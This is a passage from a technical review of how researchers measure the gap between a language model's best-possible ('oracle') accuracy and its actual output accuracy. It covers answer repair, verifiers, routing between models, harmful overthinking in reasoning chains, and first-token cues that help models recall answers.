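| GPQA Diamond | Original | 19.2 | 28.9 | 5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Repaired | 45.5 | 42.2 | 19.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Original | 40.7 | 58.0 | 23.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Repaired | 47.7 | 47.8 | 22.8 |

The output score on GPQA Diamond more than tripled from 5.6 percent, but it remained below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options. The original score is therefore almost no evidence of the model's knowledge of science, and mostly reflects how often the program could read a letter from the answer. In a separate comparison, forcing the model to produce a valid letter gave 29.8 percent, against 23.2 percent for the repair stage.

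On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the repair raised the oracle score by 7 points while the output score fell by 0.8 points. One of the repaired pools, with three votes for A and one for J, the correct answer, had five readable answers. Five random guesses among ten options would include the right one 41 percent of the time. Some of the oracle gain may therefore come from lucky guesses, which no selector could reliably identify. Ma and colleagues also found that majority voting selected few of the new correct answers, and that the repair removed some correct candidates from the original pools.

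Changing only the grading rule had a much larger effect. When the program looked for numbers in the original MMLU-Pro candidates, the output score was 1.0 percent and the oracle score was 3.7 percent. When it looked for letters in the same candidates, the scores were 23.6 and 40.7 percent. The gap grew from about 3 points to 17 because correct answers that the program fails to recognize are missing from the oracle score too. Bad formatting can therefore hide an oracle gap as well as create one.

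A test in which the oracle score stayed fixed gives better evidence that formatting can widen a gap. On 512 MMLU-Pro questions, with candidates from another model family, removing stray text and duplicates left the oracle score at 55.5 percent and raised the output score from 19.9 to 22.5 percent. The presentation of the candidates thus accounted for about 2.5 points of the roughly 36-point gap. In another test, the selector evidently responded to more than the content of the answers, because changing only the marker before the final answer made it switch its choice on about 10 percent of eligible questions. The change had little effect on overall accuracy.

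### How selectors choose

The simplest selector, a majority vote, needs no training, but it fails whenever the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer. It also needs answers that software can compare, so it doesn't work directly on essays or on differently written programs that do the same thing.

A verifier, also called a reward model, gives each candidate a score. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, distinguish outcome reward models, which score a whole answer, from process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. In best-of-n selection, the program returns the candidate with the highest score. In a weighted vote, it adds up the scores of candidates that agree and returns the answer with the highest total. If three candidates have the answer 2 and score 0.2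 each, while one has the answer 25 and scores 0.9, a plain vote returns 2, but a weighted vote returns 25 because the three scores for 2 total only 0.6.

A verifier fails when it scores a wrong answer above the right ones, and a larger pool contains more wrong answers that could score that high. Suppose a verifier scores a right answer above a wrong one 90 percent of the time. If the comparisons were independent, a single right answer would outscore all of seven wrong answers only 48 percent of the time. Verifiers also add computation, since they are often as large as the model whose answers they score. Piotrowski and colleagues use a much smaller verifier, a set of decision trees that takes as input the model's hidden states at the last 16 tokens of an answer.

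These methods developed alongside repeated sampling. Researchers were training verifiers for whole answers by 2021 and for single steps by 2023, and majority voting became a standard baseline. In 2024, Snell and colleagues studied when extra computation at answering time could replace a larger model. The same year, Brown and colleagues sampled 10,000 attempts per problem. Their high scores on mathematics relied on the answer key, which made the difference between finding a correct answer and choosing it very visible.

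More recent models still show large gaps. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) tested six models on four mathematics benchmarks and found an average gap of 14.4 points between the accuracy of one sample and the oracle score over 32. The gap was largest for smaller models on harder benchmarks. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a model can close such a gap by spending longer judging its own candidates. With OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model on programming problems, selection accuracy levelled off as the judging budget grew, for every pool size tested. A significant gap to the oracle also remained on problems from the HMMT mathematics competition. On those problems, with a pool of 128 candidates, a better method of comparing candidates scored 8 points higher than an earlier one. The gap is therefore partly due to the method, and not only to a limit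 on what the model can recognise.

A selector can also do harm, because it may reject a first answer that was right. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) counted both effects on GPQA Diamond, using five answers per question from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over three runs, there were 594 cases:

- The first answer was right in 283 cases.
- In 18 others, the first answer was wrong but one of the other four was right, so the oracle gap was only 3 points.
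- A language model acting as the judge recovered 5 of those 18 and spoiled 15 of the 283, for a net loss of 10.

The judge spoiled only 5.3 percent of the right answers, but there were far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to recover, so it would have had to spoil no more than about 1.8 percent to break even. A majority vote also lost 10 cases. In 520 of the 594 cases, all five answers were the same, so the selector had nothing to choose between. Piotrowski and colleagues try to limit this kind of damage by keeping the first answer unless its verifier score is low, in which case they draw more samples or ask the model to correct itself.

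Voting over a diffusion model's drafts and selecting among paths through a network's layers also gave weak results, which fits the same pattern. But a conversion rate depends on both the selector and the pool it chooses from, so a low rate may reflect a poor selector, a poor format or a pool full of guesses.

### Choosing between models

The same problem is harder for routers, since most have to choose a model before seeing any answers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on a pool of 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The leading methods scored about the same as each other and came close to a simple rule that used the best model for each dataset. This suggests that they mostly learned to tell mathematics from programming rather than to identify which model suits an individual question.

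The routers did worst on the questions where the choice of model mattered most. On the 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two leading routers picked a correct model 24.6 and 23.2 percent of the time. Choosing at random would succeed at most 15 percent of the time, so the routers did better than chance, but they still missed about three quarters of the available successes.

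Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, examined a pool of 66 models. On GPQA, the best single model scored 80.3 percent and the oracle 99.6 percent. With that many models, guessing alone could produce such a high oracle score. A basic router did worse than always using the best single model on three of four benchmarks, including GPQA. On the fourth, a set of olympiad mathematics problems called Omni-MATH, it closed about 8 percent of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. That gap was nearly the same on GPQA and Omni-MATH, at 19 and 20 points, so its size did not predict whether a router could improve on the best single model.

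Even the real part of the gap between a pool's oracle score and its members' scores doesn't describe the ability of any one model. Suppose a test is half chemistry and half history, and one model answers only the chemistry questions correctly while another answers only the history questions correctly. The pair's oracle score is 100 percent, and each model's own score is 50 percent. There may be no prompt or sampling method that gets the chemistry answers out of the history model. Adding a model to a pool can also raise the oracle score without changing the other models. A gap between models measures how much their successes differ, whereas a gap between samples from the same model is at least some evidence about that model.

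### Where a program can check the answer

The argument that selection is part of the ability is weakest where a program can select the answer. A proof assistant checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, and unit tests check how a program behaves. The main difference between these checks and most oracle scores is that oracle scores usually rely on an answer key, which requires someone to have solved the problem already.

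With a perfect checker, the conversion rate is 100 percent and the output score equals the oracle score, but the user needs more computation. If a model finds a valid proof in 1 percent of its attempts, it needs 100 attempts on average, and 459 for a 99 percent chance of success. Generating many attempts can be fast. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) studied models that turn compiled programs back into source code, and generating 100 candidates took about 12.6 seconds per program. Among programs with at least one candidate that compiled, the oracle scored 16 to 33 points above a random choice from the pool. A user who has the original program can often reject many of the wrong candidates by running it and each candidate on the same inputs.

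Most checkers are imperfect, however. Bay and Yearick point out that a wrong answer can pass a finite set of tests or satisfy a learned reward model. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the program keeps sampling until the checker accepts something. If a share p of the samples is right, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

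With p = 10 percent and f = 5 percent, this is 69 percent. For a harder problem with p = 1 percent, it falls to 17 percent, because wrong answers that pass the checker far outnumber right ones. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that the checker accepts an answer, but doesn't improve these figures. An oracle score computed with the same faulty tests would not reveal the problem, since it would count the wrong answers that pass as successes.

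Where a sound checker exists, someone who thinks choosing is part of the ability can still say that the ability belongs to the model and the checker together. Harding and Sharadin allow for this when they suggest treating a model with sufficiently complex scaffolding as a new model. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone who wants a working program or a valid proof. It matters much more for a medical question or a legal opinion, where no program can confirm the answer. Bay and Yearick argue that most uses are like this, and that the accuracy users get in them depends on selection, however many correct answers the model could have produced.

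## Do reasoning models lose correct answers by thinking longer?

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. A model may reach the right answer partway through and then replace it, as the diffusion model did with its 25. Researchers call this harmful overthinking. They measure it by comparing a model's normal score with the score it would get if an oracle stopped each chain at the best moment. Their estimates of the gap range from about 2 points to more than 30.

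Overthinking is a good test of the three views. If the gap is unused ability, a model that reached the right answer partway through and then lost it should lose it again when it continues from the same point, and a sensible stopping rule should prevent some of these losses. If the gap comes from choosing with the answer key, it should grow with the number of stopping points and shrink when measured on new text. If choosing is part of the ability, researchers should measure how well a model or program can decide when to stop without the key.

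### Forced answers

An unfinished reasoning chain usually contains no gradable answer, so researchers have to extract one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) do this every 512 tokens in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Their program copies the text so far, closes the thinking section in the copy, and adds a cue for a boxed final answer. The model then writes up to 48 tokens by greedy decoding. The original chain continues unchanged, so a chain of 4,096 tokens gives up to eight forced answers and one normal ending.

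Closing the thinking section is often not enough to get an answer. When Zhou and colleagues cut 160 chains short and left out the cue, the model gave no boxed answer in 69 percent of cases and tended to resume its reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced answer were either both right or both wrong about 86 percent of the time. Many forced answers are therefore ones the model would not have given at that point.

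Zhou and colleagues also showed how easily a forced answer can change. At 90 points where the forced answer was right, they inserted a sentence stating that a particular wrong answer was correct. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right in only 32 percent of cases and repeated the inserted answer in 64 percent. But when the chains were allowed to continue, 93.6 percent ended correctly, compared with 94.4 percent without the insertion. A forced answer can therefore repeat the latest claim in the text even when the model would reach a different answer if it continued. Presumably a forced answer can also be right just because the correct number was the last one mentioned.

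### Stopping at the best sentence

Part of the evidence for large losses comes from *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which forced an answer at the end of every sentence of the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had to count the different values an expression can take when parentheses are added. It found the right answer, 4, but went on to check more arrangements and answered 14.

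Song and colleagues ran the oracle on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Stopping the model's thinking at the best sentence raised accuracy by 8 points and cut thinking tokens by 72 percent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and a test of calling software tools. On AIME, a difficult competition with 30 problems a year, they report that stopping there recovered 61 percent of the failures, though the accuracies they give imply about 57 percent. They conclude that a substantial portion of failures come from overthinking rather than inability.

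They then built a stopping rule that works without the answer key. At the end of each sentence, the rule compares the probability of the marker that ends the thinking section with that of the most likely other token, and stops if

log(probability of the other token / probability of the end marker) ≤ 0.1

This means the other token is at most about 10 percent more likely than the marker. The table compares the rule, also called ThinkBrake, with the oracle.

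| Benchmark | Normal score (%) | Oracle stopping (%) | ThinkBrake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| MATH500 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.1 | 86.7 | 67.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.2 | 93.3 | 62.8 |

The rule lowered this model's average across six benchmarks, including two science and general reasoning tests, from 83.7 to 79.7 percent while saving 26.5 percent of the thinking tokens. For five other models, the average on the same benchmarks changed by −1.7 to +0.3 points. On tool use, the rule raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average from 84.3 to 86.6 percent.

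Song and colleagues found that the rule stopped before the oracle on only two of the 16 AIME problems that the oracle got right and the rule got wrong. They therefore blame the lower scores on flawed reasoning after the solution rather than on stopping too early. But the normal chains, which ran even longer, scored 10 to 13 points higher than the stopped ones, a difference of about seven of the 60 AIME problems. In such cases, a right answer appeared, was gone by the time the rule stopped the chain, and would probably have returned if the chain had continued. The oracle counts the first appearance of a right answer, so a rule can stop later than the oracle and still stop too early.

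An AIME chain from this model averages about 20,000 tokens. If a sentence has about 20 tokens, the oracle can choose from roughly 1,000 forced answers per problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is seldom right, but numbers that appear in the working are much better guesses. The oracle's AIME scores also equal exactly 26 and 28 problems out of 30, which suggests a single run, while the normal scores are averages over 32 runs. A few lucky answers in that run would noticeably change the gap between the oracle and normal scores.

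### The answer now and the answer at the end

To decide whether to stop, one needs two probabilities for the same point in a chain. One is the probability that the answer is right if the model stops now, and the other is the probability that it will be right if the model continues. Zhou and colleagues call them the commitment and the verdict. The expected gain from stopping is

gain = P(right if stopped now) − P(right at the end)

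The paper gives an example of two chains that each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly. In one, the current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, so stopping there raises the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points. In the other, the current answer has a 25 percent chance, so stopping lowers it by 25 points. A program that predicts only whether each chain will end correctly gives both the same score, so its scores can't be used to decide which one to stop.

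Watching that prediction over time does not help either. Suppose a model has the right answer but has a 20 percent chance of abandoning it later. A perfect forecast of the final result already accounts for that risk, so it starts at 80 percent. It will rise if the model keeps the answer and fall if the model drops it, but its expected change is zero, which makes it a martingale. So a steady forecast is not evidence that further thinking is harmless.

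Zhou and colleagues estimated the difference between the two probabilities directly, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on MATH-500. They selected every chain that had a correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens, whether or not the chain later ended correctly, and found the first point where the forced answer was correct. They then had the model continue four times from each of these 379 points.

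Continuing lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer, and at only 13 did two or more lose it. Identifying these points requires the answer key, because a user would not know that the forced answer was right.

The original chains had ended wrong from 12 of the points, but 48 percent of the new continuations from those points ended correctly, compared with 98 percent from the other 367. In an earlier run with eight continuations from each point, all eight ended correctly for two of the 12 points, and none did for another two. Some of the original losses were thus bad luck in a single run and others happened repeatedly, but a count made in hindsight would attribute all 12 to overthinking.

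The repeated losses are good evidence for the first view, since the model reaches the right answer on these problems and then predictably switches to a wrong one. They are also rare. When the model generated eight new chains for each of 367 harder problems, 100 of the 2,936 chains had a correct early answer and a wrong final one. Ten problems accounted for 40 percent of these chains.

An oracle that stopped at the 512-token checkpoints gained correspondingly little. It raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 77.3 to 79.1 percent on 110 test chains, and that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 77.5 to 80.0 percent on 80 chains, a gain of two chains in each case. The oracle also saved 39 percent of the tokens, so early stopping could help more here by reducing token use than by improving accuracy.

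Without the answer key, Zhou and colleagues could not gain even the 2 points. They tried 44 settings of stopping and voting rules on the smaller model and 21 on the larger one, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two checkpoints in a row agreed cut the smaller model's accuracy to 65.5 percent, and a majority vote among the checkpoints cut it to 71.8 percent. As with the diffusion model's drafts, the early answers are probably too inaccurate to count equally in a vote. Some of the published rules check for an answer much more often than every 512 tokens, so these tests may underrate them.

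### Why accuracy falls among unfinished chains

Many claims about overthinking are based on graphs in which accuracy falls as chains get longer. Accuracy can fall this way even if no chain changes its answer. Suppose four chains are still running and three of them have the right answer. If two of those three finish, one right and one wrong chain remain, so accuracy among unfinished chains drops from 75 to 50 percent. Chains on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the remaining chains are increasingly those on hard problems.

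Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes by following the same chains from one checkpoint to the next. The table shows the total changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | Accuracy among unfinished chains (points) | Change within the same chains (points) | Effect of chains finishing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
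| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In all six models, the chains that kept running improved on balance. Some lost the right answer at individual points, but many more found it. Any drop in the overall curve occurred because successful chains had left the group.

This affects how to read *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), in which a different group reports frequent losses in two 32-billion-parameter models. The study set thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens and added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose from 37.8 percent at 2,000 tokens to 55.8 at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9 at 16,000. Every problem counts at every budget, so the drop cannot come from finished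 chains leaving the sample, but it amounts to only about half a problem.

From 12,000 tokens onwards, the same study reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers. On 60 problems, that would cut accuracy by about 90 points, which doesn't fit the study's accuracy figures. Its descriptions of individual cases are easier to accept. In one, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements by 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it "may have overcounted" and changed the answer to 198.

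Prompting a model to doubt itself could also cause losses that wouldn't otherwise occur. *When More Thinking Hurts* addresses this by examining chains that grew long without such prompting. Accuracy was 54.2 percent for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3 percent for those of 12,000 to 16,000. However, these are different chains, and the longer ones are probably on harder problems. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran a better test by inserting a sentence of general doubt at 96 points where their small model held the right answer. The continuations ended correctly 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent without the insertion. One expression of doubt did no measurable harm, although repeated ones might.

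### Larger losses on other tests

MATH-500 may simply be a test on which models seldom lose correct answers. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied one procedure to six models and four kinds of test. They divided each chain of thought into steps of about 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at the end of each step to estimate the success rate of stopping there. They compared the success rate at the best stopping point in each chain with the rate at its end.

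| Test | Average loss from the best stop to the end (points) | Thinking tokens after the best stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.8 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 4.9 | 57.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 | 59.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 17.0 | 61.4 |

The average loss was 9.0 points. On MATH-500, the loss was less than 2 points, close to the oracle gains that Zhou and colleagues measured. Nearly four fifths of the thinking on that test came after the best stopping point, so most of it was wasted rather than harmful.

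The losses on science and programming are much larger, but the method overstates them. It picks the stopping point with the highest measured success rate, so it suffers from the winner's curse, as an oracle choosing among models does. Suppose the chance of a right answer stays at 50 percent throughout a chain of 8,281 tokens, the average length in the study. The chain has about 32 stopping points. With 16 independent answers at each point, the highest measured success rate will average about 75 percent. The method would then show a loss of about 25 points, even though the chance of a right answer stayed the same.

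This error doesn't arise if the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong all the way through. It should therefore be small on MATH-500, where most answers are right and stable, and larger on GPQA, where models' answers often vary between options. The measured losses fit this pattern too, so we can't tell from the averages alone how much of the 17 points is real. Drawing new answers at the chosen stopping point would remove the error. The programming result is harder to attribute to guessing, but the winner's curse applies to it too.

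Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, report even larger gaps. They forced an answer at every line break and let the oracle stop at the first correct one. For the open model Qwen3, this raised accuracy from 55.8 to 77.9 percent on GPQA and from 58.3 to 91.7 percent on AIME 2025. InternS1 gained 20 points on GPQA and 33 on AIME. Across several models that reason about images, the average gain was nearly 10 points.

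Guessing could account for the whole GPQA gap. Qwen3 ended on a wrong option for 44 percent of the questions, and for half of those it had given the right option earlier in the chain. When a chain ends on a wrong option, one of the three other options is right. If the forced answers along the chain included one or two of these three at random, they would include the right one about half the time. The chains averaged about 125 lines, so the forced answer could easily have changed once or twice.

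The AIME gap cannot arise so easily, but it may be based on very few problems. All of Qwen3's AIME percentages are multiples of 1/12, so they could come from as few as 12 answers. The oracle could also choose from about 370 stopping points per chain.

Caldarella and colleagues compare question formats to argue that luck doesn't explain the early correct answers. If it did, models should lose more correct answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, but they lost fewer. Among image questions with a correct answer somewhere in the chain, 11 percent of multiple-choice questions ended wrong, compared with 24 percent of free-form ones. This is fair evidence that guessing among options is not the main cause, but it isn't conclusive. The free-form questions may also be harder and lead to longer chains, which would give the oracle more points at which to stop.

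Another language model classified the errors in 4,842 reasoning chains where a model abandoned a correct answer. It labeled most of the errors as misread images or faulty logic, and few as calculation errors. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It later changed its answer to herring, even though it reasoned that herring would increase.

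One of their graphs makes the losses look much more common than they are. It shows that after a model first reaches the right answer, its chance of still being right falls to about 20 percent over the next 100 steps. But in their early-stopping test, 66.5 percent of answers were right at the end and another 10.1 percent had been right earlier, so about 87 percent of the chains that ever reached the right answer also ended with it. The 20 percent figure must either cover only the minority of chains that run that long or count as losses some answers that the model later recovered.

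Their practical rule, like the others, did not achieve the gain. Stopping once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, and stopping when it had stayed the same for two lowered it to 63.2 percent.

### Why the estimates differ

Two of the studies tested the same version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which helps separate the possible causes. The table shows how much an oracle could gain in each study by stopping the reasoning early.

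| Study | Model | Stopping points | Test | Oracle gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Every sentence | MATH-500 | 4.5 |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | About every 256 tokens | MATH-500 | 1.2 |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Every sentence | AIME 2024–2025 | 13.4 |
| Guan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | About every 256 tokens | AIME 2024–2026 | 2.5 |
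| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3 | Every line | AIME 2025 | 33.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Every 512 tokens | MATH-500 | 1.8 |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Every 512 tokens | MATH-500 | 2.5 |

With the same model and nearly the same tests, the gain on AIME drops from 13.4 to 2.5 points. The most likely reason is that the two studies define success differently. Song and colleagues count a problem as solved if a single forced answer at any of perhaps 1,000 sentences is right. Guan and colleagues use far fewer stopping points and average 16 answers at each. If the best point in a chain gives the right answer once in 16 tries and the end never does, Guan and colleagues record a loss of 6 points, whereas Song and colleagues' method records a full success if it happens to sample the one right answer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the AIME years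 and possibly the token limits differ.

Zhou and colleagues tested how checkpoint spacing alone affects the number of chains found to have an early right answer and a wrong final one. Among 240 chains, they found five with checkpoints every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven with checkpoints every 256. The two additional chains each had a brief correct answer that fell between the more widely spaced checkpoints. In the larger model's original chains, going from 1,024 to 512 tokens raised the count from three to nine. Closer spacing can only add cases, but Zhou and colleagues did not check after every sentence, so how far the count would rise is unknown.

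An oracle gain can exceed the expected benefit of stopping because the oracle chooses with hindsight, as the 12 chains that ended in wrong answers showed. Hindsight does not explain why Song and colleagues found a larger gain than Zhou and colleagues, since both oracles used the answer key to choose.

The measured loss rate also varies with the task. Guan and colleagues found a ninefold difference between MATH-500 and GPQA using the same method, though the winner's curse inflates the contrast. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a harder test on which their small model scored 48.8 percent, 3.8 percent of chains lost an early right answer, about the same as on MATH-500. On AIME, none of 120 chains lost one, but only 12 had an early right answer to lose, so the true loss rate among such chains could be as high as about 25 percent.

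A short token limit could hide losses that happen late in a chain. Zhou and colleagues mainly used a limit of 4,096 tokens, and about 40 percent of the chains reached it, so the "final" answers of those chains were forced as well. To check for later losses, they ran new chains with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Of these, 3.3 percent lost an early right answer, compared with 2.5 percent when they cut the same chains off at 4,096. Longer thinking added few losses for this model on this test. The AIME chains in *ThinkBrake* are longer still.

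Differences between models are the least tested explanation. Zhou and colleagues found loss rates between 1.9 and 3.8 percent in six models with at most 8 billion parameters. Guan and colleagues found average losses between 5.6 and 13.4 points in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in the DeepSeek family the smallest model lost the most. All of these studies used open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

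### A vote over partial chains

One method seems to recover a good deal of this loss without using the answer key. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut a finished reasoning chain wherever the model wrote a word such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". They had the same model continue from each cut to a new answer, then took the most common answer. In one example, the original chain ended with 50, but the most common answer was 96, which was correct.

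The tests covered seven open models on AIME 2024 and 2025. The largest gains were 13.3 points (four problems out of 30) and 10 points (three problems). Most models gained or stayed level, but one lost 6.7 points in one setting and another lost 3.3. Answers varied less on problems the models got right than on those they got wrong, so agreement among answers could serve as a rough measure of confidence.

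The model goes on reasoning after each cut, so these are not forced answers. The method therefore resembles the one in which a diffusion model rewrites part of its response, and the method's gains come from new candidates. Hammoud and colleagues compared it with a single chain, which uses far less computation. A majority vote over the same number of fresh chains would be a fairer comparison.

The token limit may also have helped the method. The original chain had to finish within 8,192 tokens, the most the model could produce in one call, but a continuation from a late cut could add up to 8,192 more to the text before the cut. Song and colleagues found that a similar model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, used about 12,000 thinking tokens on an average AIME problem. Some of the original chains therefore probably hit the limit before reaching an answer, and in those cases the model gained by thinking for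 longer.

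## Does a model recognise a correct answer it does not produce?

An oracle that stops a reasoning chain at the best moment uses the answer key to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model can tell them apart without the key, even when it gives a wrong answer itself, luck can't fully explain the oracle gap, because a model that was only guessing would have no basis for preferring the right answer.

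If a model can recognise a correct answer it does not produce, that would support the view that models hold answers they do not give. If choosing an answer counts as part of the ability, the recognition must also be strong enough for the model to pick that answer in practice. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, because a model may be able to rule out the wrong options. A fair test therefore has to compare the right answer with wrong ones that a model without the knowledge would be equally likely to choose.

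### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from psychology in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. Sok and colleagues started a model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding.

They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English factual questions. The main results leave out single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The cue corrected 22 to 49 percent of each model's errors, and at least 40 percent for all but the three weakest models. It also made some correct answers wrong.

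| Model | Errors without the cue (% of questions) | Errors corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 93.8 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 33.3 | 44.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 48.4 | 48.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 37.8 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 25.0 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 32.3 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

The improvement did not come from starting the response for the model. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, tested on one of these two models, changed accuracy by less than a point.

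The models could often reach the same answers without a cue. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned in writing before answering, at least one of 16 samples was correct on 77 percent of the questions where the cue had corrected an error, compared with 59 percent of all the questions it had got wrong. Finding the correct sample also requires the answer key, so this result shows only that the model could reach the answers.

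### What the cue gives away

The cue comes from the answer key, so it gives the model information. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to 20 cities as the host of the 1900 Olympics, and two of them begin with P. A cue of "P" raises its chance of answering "Paris" from 5 to 50 percent, although the model still lacks the fact. In Sok and colleagues' tests, cues that gave away more tended to help more. For example, gains were smaller in Russian than in English, probably because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter.

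On 43 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the right start was already among the model's most likely first tokens, so the model needed the cue only to select among them. On the other 57 percent it was not, but the cue still corrected 40 percent of these errors. The cue is most likely to work as a hint in this second group.

Sok and colleagues tested this with a crossed-cue control. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two places, and gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of the correct answer and once with the first token of the other question's answer. If the answers are Paris and London, the model continues from "P" and from "L" on both questions. Each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is always easy to continue can't bias the result. The model also had to assign the two tokens similar probabilities,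 within a factor of about 2.7.

A model that used the cue only as a hint should treat the two starts alike. The models did change their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one, but they continued the right start with more confidence on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, where chance would give 50 percent. Confidence here means how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens as it wrote the rest of the answer.

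| Model | More confident after the right start (%) | Accuracy without a cue (%) | Accuracy with the more confident of the two starts (%) | Accuracy with the right start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.7 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.0 | 26.9 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 64.2 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

The samples contain between about 1,500 and 2,800 questions per model, so chance can't explain the preference. But the preference is modest. A model would produce these figures if it always recognised just 20 to 33 percent of the right starts and guessed on the rest. Recognition was better where the model could finish the answer. A wrong start almost never led to a right answer, so the last two columns imply that, when the right start did lead to one, the model was more confident in it about 75 to 84 percent of the time.

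The control may not remove every hint. Two questions can both ask for a person when one is about a French novelist and the other about an American president. A model that knows only that the answer should be French could prefer the right start without knowing the fact. Matching the probabilities of the two starts should remove part of this advantage. When Sok and colleagues also matched answers by narrower types, such as city or country, for Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which total confidence favoured the right starts fell only from 72 to 69 percent. The preference is therefore good evidence that the models hold some information about the right answer, though they may sometimes hold less than the whole fact.

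### Searching without the answer key

In the crossed-cue control, the answer key supplies one of the two starts. Sok and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with starts chosen without the key. For each of 36 characters, A to Z and 0 to 9, they took the model's most probable token beginning with that character and let the model finish the answer. At least one of the 36 answers was right on 64.2 percent of the questions, while the model's normal answer was right on 50.0 percent.

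Choosing the answer with the highest total probability gave 52.2 percent, a gain of about 2 of the 14 points available. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers at each step, did slightly better at 53.0 percent. Choosing by confidence in the continuation alone gave only 45.7 percent, because it discarded many answers that had been right.

The search fails because the model is usually more confident after its own wrong start than after the right one. On questions where its normal answer began with the wrong character, it was more confident after the right character than after a typical alternative 83 percent of the time, but more confident than after its own choice only 40 percent of the time. This recognition is too weak to overturn most of the model's errors, which helps explain why answer-blind selectors recover so little of the oracle gap. Sok and colleagues conclude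 that choosing among starts will need evidence from outside the model, such as retrieved documents.

### Whether a probe reads the model or learns the task

Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues did this with a probe, which ranked answers better than any score based on the model's outputs. However, a probe's success may come from its own training.

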